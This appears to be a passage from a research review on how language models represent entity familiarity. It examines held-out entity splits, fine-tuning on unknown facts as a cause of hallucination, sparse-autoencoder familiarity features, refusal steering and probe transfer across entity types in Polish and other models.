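The strongest control is to choose what goes into the training text. *It's All Training* (2026) comes close to this. It introduces SYNTH, a training set of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from about 58,000 chosen articles, nearly all from Wikipedia. The researchers trained several models on this text alone. The largest, Baguettotron-MoE, has 13 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them for each token.

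The researchers asked the model "What do you know about ...?" for 500 entities whose articles were among the seeds and 600 whose articles were not. The 600 came from Wikipedia's "Good Articles", excluding anything on its lists of vital topics. The researchers matched the two groups on entity type (26% are people) and on daily page views, with medians of 186 and 213. Otherwise, the seeds would have been more prominent, which could have explained any difference.

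A second model then split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the Wikipedia article. Precision is S / (S + C), where S is the number of supported claims and C is the number of contradicted claims. It excludes answers in which the model abstained, because a statement such as "I have no information about this" would otherwise yield claims that count as supported.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same questions to OLMoE, a model that also uses about 1 billion parameters per token but was trained on ordinary web text.

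| Model | Entities | Abstained | Precision when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron-MoE | 500 seeds | 20% | 82% |
| Baguettotron-MoE | 600 held out | 67% | 62% |
| OLMoE | 500 seeds | 1% | 83% |
| OLMoE | 600 held out | 7% | 81% |

The OLMoE rows matter most for designing an entity split. The same 600 entities are unfamiliar to one model and mostly familiar to the other. OLMoE was about as precise on them as on the seeds, so they are not much harder in themselves. If the researchers had tested only OLMoE and called the 600 entities "held out", they might have concluded that its knowledge carried over to new entities, even though its training text had probably covered most of them.

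The 62% overstates how often the article supported Baguettotron-MoE's claims, because precision ignores claims that the article neither supports nor contradicts. Such claims made up more than half of what the model wrote about held-out entities when it answered. Only 27% of all its claims about these entities were supported, compared with 43% of OLMoE's.

The researchers also checked whether held-out entities were mentioned in the training text. No held-out article was used to write that text, but an article about one entity often names others. A search of all 78 million training examples found 298 of the 600 titles at least once. On the 302 titles that never appeared, Baguettotron-MoE abstained 74% of the time and OLMoE 12%, a slightly larger gap than on all 600.

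Exact matching produces both false matches and missed ones. It counted "The 1", a song title, 87,597 times, nearly always as ordinary text, and it found "Mario Bros." inside longer names. It also missed entities that appeared under another name. Adding Wikipedia's alternative titles raised the matches to 360 and left 240 clean entities, on which the abstention rates were 77% and 15%. Both models abstained less on the entities whose titles did occur. OLMoE never trained on SYNTH, so its lower abstention rate on those entities can only be because they are better known in general.

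Unfamiliarity is not the only cause of abstention here. One in five of the questions used to write SYNTH's factual material were designed to call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. The 67% therefore shows that a model given many examples of refusal can also refuse when asked about entities outside its training articles. A model with the same gaps in its knowledge but no such examples might have answered nearly everything. Comparing seeds with held-out entities is safer than comparing the two models, because the same model, with the same training to refuse, was tested on both groups.

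### Removing facts from the training text

Researchers can also delete selected facts and train again, instead of choosing which articles to include. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this to find out whether a model can state in Persian what it learned in English. They started with a small English model and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in. For 500 facts, they made several versions of the Persian text and trained a separate model on each. Each model had to pick the right answer from five similar options, so guessing gives 20%.

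| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian | Accuracy in Persian on facts missed in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2% | 30.1% |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Sentences with the subject replaced by neutral ones | 28.0% | 19.7% |

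When Oji and colleagues deleted only the sentences that contained both a fact's subject and its answer, such as Einstein and physics for Einstein's field of work, the model still did much better than one trained only on English. Its accuracy barely fell even on facts it got wrong in English, which it could not have carried over from English. They suspect that it picked up the link between subject and answer from neighbouring sentences. When they removed every sentence that named the subject, accuracy on those facts fell to the level of the English-only model.

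That removed 8.5% of the Persian text, but having less text does not explain the drop in accuracy. Accuracy did not fall in the random version, which lost nearly as much text but kept every sentence that named a subject or an answer.

In the last version, the neutral sentences included the name but none of the facts. The model got 22 fewer of the 500 facts right than when the name was removed altogether. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model formed a shallow Persian representation of the name that interfered with what it had learned in English, or that repeating similar sentences did some general harm. Either way, a model can be trained on a name many times without learning anything about the entity, and anyone who judged familiarity by counting the name would class that entity as familiar.

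None of these deletions made the entities unfamiliar to the model as a whole. With every Persian mention removed, it still got 51.6% of the facts right in English. It could also still guess in Persian, where accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.4% when the wrong options were random instead of similar, partly because a Persian name makes an Iranian city a likely answer. To make an entity new to the model, researchers would have to remove it from every language and every stage of training, then retrain the model from scratch. That is feasible for this model, which has 572 million parameters, but far too expensive to repeat for each new split of a large model.

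## Whether fine-tuning on new facts causes errors on held-out relations

Developers usually fine-tune a chatbot on answers written by people or other models, and some of those answers contain facts the chatbot didn't learn in pretraining. Several researchers suspected that this teaches a model to make things up, because the training rewards it for stating facts it hasn't learned. If this becomes a general habit, a model fine-tuned on the locations of unfamiliar places should also make more mistakes about who founded well-known companies.

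Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on new facts also caused errors on the seven held-out relations, though the effect was a bit over a third as strong as on the relations used in fine-tuning. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and most later experiments investigating it held out no relations.

### Fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on Unknown facts

Every training set had 6,142 questions with the same mix of relations. Only the share of facts that SliCK labels Unknown varied, from none to all. Gekhman and colleagues used real facts because invented ones could behave differently. For example, teaching a model that Barack Obama was born in London would probably overwrite a fact instead of adding one.

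They trained each version for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which point it answered every training question correctly. They also recorded its accuracy at the epoch with the best score on a separate set of questions. This early stopping point came after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the Known facts but few of the Unknown ones.

Test accuracy served as a proxy for hallucination. A filter kept the training and test questions from sharing subjects or objects, so learning the new facts shouldn't help with the test, and questions the original model couldn't answer should stay wrong. Any difference in accuracy between two fine-tuned versions should therefore come mostly from facts the original model knew.

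The researchers then related accuracy, in percent, to what the model had fitted so far:

accuracy = β₀ + β_K × (Known facts fitted / all training facts) + β_U × (Unknown facts fitted / all training facts).

| Test questions | β₀ | β_K | β_U | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 trained relations | 36.9 | +7.3 | −8.3 | 0.86 |
| 7 held-out relations | 36.2 | +3.2 | −3.0 | 0.95 |

If half the training facts are Known and half are Unknown, the formula predicts that a model that has fitted only the Known half will score 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 = 40.6% on the trained relations and 36.2 + 3.2 × 0.5 = 37.8% on the held-out ones. Fitting the Unknown half too should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.2 points on the trained relations and 3.0 × 0.5 = 1.5 points on the held-out ones. In the real run with this mixture, accuracy on the trained relations fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The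 predicted accuracies on the trained relations are a couple of points too low, but the predicted drop matches the measured one.

R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the formula accounts for. The values are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem, because the data points are successive epochs of the same few runs, not independent experiments.

A second comparison is better evidence that the Unknown facts cause the harm. Gekhman and colleagues removed them from each training set and trained on the Known facts that remained. With early stopping, this made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained with Unknown facts were much worse, while those trained without them had barely declined. Neither long training nor a shortage of Known facts can explain this gap. The pattern was the same but weaker on the held-out relations, with drops of up to 6 points, compared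 with up to 14 on the trained relations.

### What a drop in accuracy can mean

The harm therefore extends to other relations, at least in this one model. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learned to produce answers without any basis in its knowledge. Accuracy alone can't establish that, because the model may have forgotten the facts, or may still store them but fail to recall them. Under exact match, even a change in how detailed its answers usually are would lower the score. The researchers acknowledge that they count forgetting as hallucination.

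When the model was trained only on Unknown facts, its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions from the trained relations fell from 95.6% at early stopping to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

One possible remedy is to keep the Unknown questions but change their answers to "I don't know". With the half-and-half mixture, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 epochs it answered slightly fewer questions, but its accuracy on those was the same. This removed the late decline in accuracy, but the model correctly answered only 36% of all test questions at early stopping (0.618 × 0.587), compared with 43% under ordinary fine-tuning.

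### Imitating the unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model copies the kind of answer it saw for unfamiliar training questions. When it can't connect a question to its answer, it can still reduce its training error by learning what such answers look like on average. The best strategy is a "blind guess", the single distribution of answers P that minimises

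Σ loss(P, answer i), summed over the unfamiliar training examples i.

This guess doesn't depend on the question. The hypothesis is that the model falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

To test this, the experimenters fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters for familiar questions, but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. In a control version where the correct answers to both kinds of question were spread evenly, its predictions moved towards an even split among all four letters.

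A similar experiment on TriviaQA trained a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. The model learned to say it mainly when a test question was unfamiliar. When the experimenters instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen training questions, the model said it about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar test questions.

The idea also holds for reinforcement learning, in which the model is scored on its own answers. With +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. This is better than abstaining if abstaining scores −3, but worse if it scores 0. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed in the first case and abstained in the second. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend changing the answers or rewards attached to unfamiliar examples. For long texts, where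 a second model assigns the rewards, they train that model not to overrate claims it can't judge.

These experiments convincingly explain what a model outputs when it has no answer. In the PaLM 2-S result, however, the model lost answers it could give before fine-tuning. Imitation could explain that loss only if fine-tuning also made the model treat familiar questions as unfamiliar.

### Less attention to the name

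Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trace the errors to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the facts about 2,000 of them, so they knew which facts it had seen. They then used half of those 2,000 people as the source of Known facts for fine-tuning and the other half for test questions.

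The baseline version trained on Known facts of all four kinds. In each of four other versions, the experimenters replaced all the facts of one kind with facts about the remaining 1,000 people. The table shows the average across these four versions.

| Test questions | Baseline accuracy | After one kind became all new |
|---|---|---|
| The kind with new facts | 54.0% | 24.9% |
| The other three kinds | 54.0% | 52.5% |
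| EntityQuestions | 19.9% | 16.4% |

Performance on the other three kinds hardly fell, probably because the model was still practising on Known facts of those kinds. It had no such practice for EntityQuestions, where the relative loss was larger. This partly supports the finding that the harm spreads across relations, but the test is rough. The model could originally answer all 1,000 questions at least some of the time, yet even the baseline got only a fifth right, so training on the invented biographies must already have changed how it answered ordinary questions. The test also seems to include "Where was X educated?", which is close to the university questions.

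As the share of new facts rose, both attention to the person's name and accuracy fell. When Dang and colleagues penalised changes in the attention layers' outputs, the model lost less accuracy both on the affected kind of fact and on EntityQuestions. But on EntityQuestions, attention to the name fell even further under the penalty. They suggest this is because training on Known facts normally increases attention to names, and the penalty blocks that increase too. Still, since the penalty reduced the accuracy loss while attention to the name fell further, reduced attention can't fully explain the loss.

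If the model attends less to the name, it must attend more to the other words, so the errors should spread to questions with similar wording. The experimenters tested this with reasoning questions about the same people. Fine-tuning on new facts lowered accuracy by 19% on questions with the same meaning and nearly the same words, by 17% on questions with similar words but a different meaning, and by only 7% on questions with the same meaning but different words.

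Their remedy, KnownPatch, saves some Known facts for the end of training. When a fifth of the data was saved this way, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on Known facts, and accuracy on EntityQuestions was slightly higher than that model's. Mixing the same facts in at random worked less well. KnownPatch also helped with kinds of fact that were not among the saved facts.

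### Interference between similar names

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning on new facts damages stored facts about entities with similar internal representations. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on known facts about real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the codes.

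With 10,000 facts, the experimenters also tried names in between, and measured how similar the original model's representations of them were to those of real cities:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
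| Pieces of real place names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory shows why overlap would matter. Represent each subject by a list of numbers k, and let the network store facts by linking each k to an answer. One training step on a new fact then changes the score of any answer y to an old question by

learning rate × (effect of the new answer on y) × (k_new · k_old).

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two names. A random code used in place of Bergadena overlaps much less with Milan, so it shifts that answer less.

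Kaplan and colleagues take the fact that the codes were harmless as evidence against two rival explanations. If the model were running out of storage, a million codes should displace as many old facts as a million names. If it were learning a general habit of answering without knowledge, it should learn that habit just as well from codes. The first argument seems strong, but the second is weaker because a model can easily tell a code from a real name and might learn to guess only when it sees a code.

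The experimenters tested remedies on real EntityQuestions facts, half of them HighlyKnown and half Unknown. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on other known facts fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. For self-distillation, they first trained the model on Known facts for one epoch and froze a copy of it. They then continued training with a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from the copy's. With this method, the model learned 93% of the new facts and kept 91% accuracy on the other known facts.

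Updating only the attention layers also kept 93% accuracy, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. This method suits developers who want to teach a format without teaching facts. Updating only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, did as much damage as ordinary fine-tuning. The harm can therefore occur without changes to the attention layers' parameters, although the attention patterns that Dang and colleagues measured could still shift because those layers receive different inputs.

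### Lost facts or blocked access

*MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) repeated the PaLM 2-S design on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Llama scored 33.3% when trained only on Known facts and 17.8% when trained only on Unknown facts. The other two models had gaps of about the same size, so the original result was not peculiar to PaLM 2-S.

The researchers then looked for the missing facts with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. They picked features whose activity rose or fell steadily as the share of Unknown facts grew, and strengthened or suppressed them one at a time while the model answered. The best single feature raised Llama's score from 17.8% to 23.8%, closing 39% of the gap. The best features closed 21% of the gap in Gemma and 38% in Mistral.

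No retraining took place, so the extra correct answers must have come from information still in the parameters or from better guessing. The Known-only version also got between 72% and 87% of the recovered answers right, which Dimakopoulos and colleagues interpret as restored access to stored facts. But guessing is hard to rule out. For one Llama feature, which responds to place names, more than half of the recovered answers were to "Which country was X created in?" The original Llama could answer 87% of the training questions of that form at least some of the time. A feature that only pushed the model towards naming countries would also recover many answers that the Known-only version gets right.

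### Which explanations fit the held-out relations

Only two of the five studies tested relations outside the fine-tuning data:

| Study | Proposed cause | Test questions | Relations held out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Learning to answer without knowledge | 12 trained relations and 7 others | Yes |
| Kang and colleagues | Imitating unfamiliar examples | New questions from the same datasets | No |
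| Dang and colleagues | Less attention to the name | Same kind, other trained kinds, EntityQuestions | Mostly, in the main experiment |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Interference between similar entities | New facts in the trained relations | No |
| Dimakopoulos and colleagues | Blocked access to stored facts | New facts in the same 12 relations | No |

Dang and colleagues also reran their experiment with real facts from four EntityQuestions relations. Accuracy on the general EntityQuestions test fell by about 7% relative to the baseline, but some of the test's questions probably use the trained relations, since they come from the same dataset.

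The attention and interference accounts both allow training on one relation to cause errors on others, but they predict different patterns. If shared wording spreads the errors, training on "Which country was X created in?" should lower accuracy more on "Which language was X written in?" than on "Who is the author of X?", even if all three questions are about books. If overlapping names spread them, accuracy should fall about equally on the last two questions, and more than on a question about companies. Gekhman and colleagues pooled their seven held-out relations into one set of coefficients, which can't separate these predictions, but an experiment that varied wording and entity type independently could.

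## Whether a signal of familiarity carries over between entity types

Wording and entity type are also hard to separate in research on how models recognise names. Several studies have found signs that models represent familiarity similarly across entity types, but only one line of work tested probes on entity types left out of their training. Those probes transferred almost perfectly between athletes, writers and musicians. Probes trained on cities did much worse on people, and a change in the question explains only part of the drop.

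### Looking for the signal in Gemma 2

Ferrando and colleagues took entities of four types from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 complete sentences about several attributes of each one.

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
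| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, year, genre |

The researchers labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. They accept that guessing causes some errors in these labels. Guessing probably also makes the labels uneven between types, because a film has six attributes, including an easily guessed genre, while a city has only four, three of which are numbers. A city may therefore have to be more familiar than a film to count as known.

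To find the signal, they used sparse autoencoders, the tool that Dimakopoulos and colleagues later used to look for lost facts. This tool rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + ...

Each direction d is a feature, the number a in front of it is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of active features. The resulting features often respond to one recognisable thing. Google had trained the Gemma 2 autoencoders on ordinary text, without labels for known and unknown entities.

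Ferrando's team read the activations at the last token of each name. Gemma processes text from left to right, so the words after the name can't affect the activation there. They then gave each feature a score for each entity type:

score = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active.

A feature's overall score was its score on its worst entity type. Here is how that rule would compare two invented features:

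| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Feature B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Feature A has the better average, but the rule selects B because A hardly works on cities. The researchers found their "known entity" feature the same way, with the subtraction reversed. In Gemma 2 2B, the known feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The most general features were in the middle layers of both Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

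Selecting features using all four entity types is a sensible way to find a general one, but it doesn't test whether that feature works on a new type. Ferrando and colleagues held out 40% of the entities rather than a whole type. A stricter test would choose the feature on three types and score it on the fourth. They give examples of the features working in sentences about companies, apps and landmarks, but report no scores for them.

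Another test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama. The known feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The unknown feature was active more often, as expected, but in the Gemma models it was inactive on almost half of the new songs. Some of those titles may have appeared in the training text anyway, for instance as the name of an older song.

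Token predictability, another possible explanation because famous names are easier to complete, accounts for very little of the features' activity. On ordinary web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the probability of the token was never above 0.07.

### Turning refusals on and off

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the model uses these features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

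new x = x + αd.

Researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the unknown feature, the model refused almost every time, for all four entity types. It even refused a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known feature reduced refusals slightly, and it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a fabricated player it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama, and in Llama the known feature didn't reduce refusals at all.

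The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features changed refusals in the chat model. The researchers take this as a sign that instruction tuning reused a mechanism learned in pretraining.

The added steering vectors were about twice the size of the activation, so steering alone is weak evidence of how much the feature matters in normal use. A second experiment provides better evidence. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction.

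They also traced part of the mechanism to certain attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. These heads carry facts from a name to the end of the sentence, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown feature to a known name reduced the heads' attention to that name. This reduction resembles the loss of attention that Dang and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on new facts.

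Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a compatible account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude declines to answer by default, because a circuit that is on for any question leads it to reply that it has too little information. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this circuit and Claude answers. The circuit stays on for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, so Claude declines. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude quite consistently answered that he plays chess.

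The circuit also explains one kind of hallucination. A name can be familiar enough to switch off the default refusal even though the model has stored nothing else about the person, and the model then makes something up. Anthropic's examples are all people, and its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so this work doesn't settle whether places and songs use the same features.

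### Holding out a whole entity type

Brzezinka's Bielik study holds out entity types. It covers Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 fabricated names of each type, for a total of 504 questions per model. The four models have 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. For people, the question is "Kim jest X?" ("Who is X?"), followed by an instruction to answer in one sentence. For cities, it is "Czym jest X?" ("What is X?").

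The study reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any of its answer. One of its measures needs no fitting at all. It is the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which shows how concentrated the activity is. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in a layer, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ² and IPR = Σ pᵢ².

The IPR is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25 when four neurons are equally active and 1 when only one is active. The study separated famous from fabricated names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 for every model and entity type, using the better of the IPR and a related measure, entropy. A linear probe reached 0.99 to 1.00.

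Scores this high call for some suspicion, and Brzezinka checked several ways in which they could mislead. If fabricated names tend to be longer than famous ones, for example, a probe could score well by detecting length. A baseline that used only the number of tokens in a name reached at most 0.68 for athletes and 0.64 for cities, and it was close to 0.5 for writers and musicians. Length could contribute a little to the scores for athletes and cities, but it can't explain a score of 0.99.

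Luck is another worry, because the study reports the best layer for each model. The largest model has 50 layers, so with two measures there are 100 chances to get a good score. For a single layer and measure, an AUROC that has nothing to do with the labels varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((42 + 42 + 1) / (12 × 42 × 42)) = 0.063.

The study counts an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6, since a reversed ranking separates the groups equally well. By chance alone, a score would then exceed 0.62 (0.5 + 1.96 × 0.063) about one time in 20. Choosing the best of 100 scores raises this threshold.

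To find out how much higher, Brzezinka shuffled the "famous" and "fabricated" labels at random and repeated the whole search, including the choice of layer. She did this 10,000 times for the two unfitted measures and 1,000 for the probe. The permutation floor, the score that only 5% of these shuffled searches exceeded, was between 0.70 and 0.74, depending on the model and method. No shuffled search matched the real result.

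Spelling is harder to rule out. The probe distinguished obscure athletes from fabricated ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91, which a pure familiarity signal shouldn't do if the models know nothing about either group. The activations evidently reflect something about invented names. This can't be the main signal within a type, because famous and obscure real names also separated at 0.96 or better. But the transfer tests compared famous names with fabricated ones, so part of what carried over may have been the spelling of invented names.

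Brzezinka's later paper, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), gives an idea of the size of this problem. A classifier that saw only the letters of a name separated real from fabricated Polish entities with an AUROC of 0.786. Probes on the activations of four models reached 0.859 to 0.934 on the same task.

### When the question changes with the entity type

With four entity types, there are 12 ways to fit a probe on one type and test it on another, and six of these involve cities. The last two columns below can be calculated from the published mean and the published gap between the two groups.

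| Bielik model | Mean transfer AUROC | Between types of people | To or from cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.987 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 4.5B | 0.959 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 7B | 0.919 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 11B | 0.931 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

All the large drops involve cities. The worst was from cities to athletes in the 7B model, at 0.637, followed by cities to musicians in the 11B model, at 0.652. If the rule about reversed rankings also covers these scores, 0.637 could mean that the city probe ranked athletes somewhat backwards.

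The question changed from "Kim jest" ("Who is") to "Czym jest" ("What is") only in the six pairings that involve cities, so the larger models' results could reflect the wording rather than a difference in how they represent places and people. Brzezinka therefore repeated the test for cities and writers with one question that suits both, "Co wiesz o X?" ("What do you know about X?").

| Bielik model | Fitted on writers, tested on cities | Fitted on cities, tested on writers |
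|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.999 | 0.978 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| 7B | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| 11B | 1.000 | 0.816 |

When the question was the same for both types, the writer probe made almost no errors on cities. Brzezinka concludes that the change of wording caused the losses in that direction, and the left column supports this. Without this control, a researcher would have attributed the losses to the entity type.

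The results in the right column are less encouraging. The worst original scores were all from cities to people, and using a shared question still left a clear loss in that direction in the three larger models. The control also left out athletes and musicians, so it can't show how far the 0.637 would have risen.

If changing the question word from "Kim" to "Czym" lowers a linear probe's AUROC, the change must alter how the activations for familiar and unfamiliar names differ. A linear probe with weights w gives an activation h the score w·h + b. If the new word added the same vector c to every activation, every score would change by w·c, so the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same.

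In the follow-up, Brzezinka kept the names but replaced the Polish question stem with an English one. When tested on new names, the Bielik probes kept 98–100% of their AUROC, while probes on two models from Google's newer Gemma-4 family kept 74–93%. How well a probe works with new wording thus depends on the model, so a wording control run on one model may not hold for another.

Nobody has yet explained why city probes carry over badly. Brzezinka suggests that the activations for places vary less, so a probe fitted on them generalises less well. Another possible reason is that famous and fabricated cities are so easy to separate. The probe separated them perfectly in every model, so many different directions may fit the 84 training names equally well, and the fitting does not favour one that also works for writers. Name length is an unlikely cause, because token counts did not distinguish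 famous cities from fabricated ones in the two larger models, where transfer was worst.

The overall means of 0.92 to 0.99 are therefore weaker evidence of transfer between entity types than they look. Three of the four types are people, so half of the pairings only change the person's occupation. Cities are the only other type, and results on cities can't show how a probe would do on films or companies. The form of the text may matter as much as the type of entity. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, but not the other way round.

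### Famous to which model?

For comparison, Brzezinka ran the same Polish questions on two Gemma-4 models. Mean transfer between types was only 0.74 and 0.77. This could mean Gemma-4 has no signal shared between types, but the probes were also weaker within a type, averaging 0.85 and 0.91.

Wrong labels are a likely cause of the weak transfer. The study's famous names were chosen for a Polish model, and Gemma-4 may hardly know some of them. The larger Gemma-4 model, with 12 billion parameters, answered correctly every time for only 7 of the 42 famous athletes. The unfitted measures were weakest for athletes and musicians, whose fame is most local to Poland, and much stronger for cities and writers. Wrong labels can weaken transfer even if the model's signal is perfectly general.

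The follow-up replaced the three groups with a sample of 1,200 real entities of the same four types, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 fabricated ones. Among the real entities, the rank correlation between a probe's score and page views was 0.57 for the largest Bielik model, but only 0.09 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.11 for Qwen3-14B. The probes for the last two models separated real names from fabricated ones but gave similar scores to popular and obscure entities.

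The PLLuM models allow a better comparison than Bielik, which differs from Gemma-4 and Qwen3 in many ways besides its Polish training text. PLLuM's developers took existing models and trained them further on Polish text. Brzezinka tested two of these models before and after that training, which left their architecture and size unchanged. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. More exposure to Polish text seems to have made the signal follow popularity more closely, as one would expect if the signal reflects what a model was trained on.

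### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

The Bielik study also checked the models' answers, but only for athletes. The table gives the number of famous athletes for whom all five answers passed. Under the lenient marking, an answer can pass if it has omissions or is cut off, but not if it invents significant achievements.

| Bielik model | Probe AUROC, famous or fabricated | Fully correct of 42, strict | Fully correct of 42, lenient |
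|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

Even the smallest model's activations separate famous athletes from fabricated ones almost perfectly, yet it got none of the 42 fully right under strict marking. A typical error was to identify the athlete correctly but add a false achievement, such as a world championship title that Lewandowski never won. A probe for familiarity therefore can't replace one that predicts correct answers. The familiarity probe's score is already so close to 1.0 at 1.5 billion parameters that it could hardly rise, and the smallest model may still recognise fewer moderately famous people than the largest does.

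The models also almost never used the signal to abstain. Brzezinka had a language model classify all 2,520 answers about athletes, including 1,680 about obscure or fabricated people. The classifier found two refusals, both from the 11B model, and one hedged answer.

The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it doesn't prevent them. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the fabricated ones and 7 of the famous ones. Those 7 refusals may have been reasonable because, although the athletes were famous in Poland, the model's activations indicated low familiarity with most of them.

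Steering gave further evidence that familiarity can affect whether this model refuses. Brzezinka took the average activation for famous athletes, subtracted the average for obscure and fabricated ones, and used the difference as a direction. Adding it at one layer cut refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to zero, and the model invented biographies instead. Subtracting it raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Random directions of the same size produced no refusals, and at high strengths they produced only broken text. Brzezinka used the same athletes to find and test the direction, and didn't try it on any other entity type.

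On the larger set of real entities, Gemma-4-12B refused 52–64% of questions about athletes, writers and musicians but only 3% of those about cities, so a test on cities alone would suggest that it almost never refuses. Brzezinka attributes the difference to a policy of caution about biographies that operates in addition to the familiarity signal. Similarly, Ferrando and colleagues left basketball players out of one experiment because a small Gemma chat model refused nearly every question about them.

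## Whether predictors of correct answers carry over between domains

A model can recognise an entity and still answer questions about it incorrectly, as the smallest Bielik model did with famous athletes. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B on facts about 3,669 football players, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of them, the model got at least one fact right and at least one wrong. The exact number depends on their lenient marking, which counted a token of the answer as known if it was among the model's 500 most probable. But a detector that uses only an entity's name gives every question about that entity the same score, so it can't identify which questions the model will get wrong for entities like these.

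Several groups have trained predictors of correct answers and tested them on new domains. Their held-out AUROC scores range from above 0.9 to about 0.5. The groups used different predictors and also defined "new domain" differently. Some changed only the type of entity, while others also changed the task and the form of the answer.

### Good rankings with bad probabilities

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know". They added an output for this estimate and fine-tuned it together with the rest of the model. This goes beyond training a probe because fine-tuning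 could change the model's activations as well as how the added output read them.

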